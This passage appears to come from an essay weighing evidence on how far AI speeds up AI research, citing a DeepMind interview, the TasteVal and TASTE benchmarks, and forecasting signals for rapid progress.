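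In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may be compatible. If each advance takes more research than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace, as in the middle column of the table. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, and executives have reasons to sound optimistic about their own company. I give the October report more weight because it rests on measurements and goes against what the company might like to announce.

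In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to 24 human experts and to AI models. The participants chose the experiments, and the same coding program ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task, and the efficiency of AI models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If these gains carry over to real projects, a laboratory could get more from the chips it already has, which would loosen the bottleneck in experiments that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. But the trend is less than a year old, and it can't continue forever, because answering any question takes some minimum number of experiments.

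Judging which projects are worth doing seems harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, over 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models did no better than chance. These results give some support to the interviewed researchers who expected good judgement to be the bottleneck, at least for questions that no experiment or proof can quickly settle.

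Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that forecasters revise any long timeline if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. The companies are best placed to measure the speedup, but they compete with each other and may not want to publish the result, so outsiders have to rely on occasional statements like DeepMind's.
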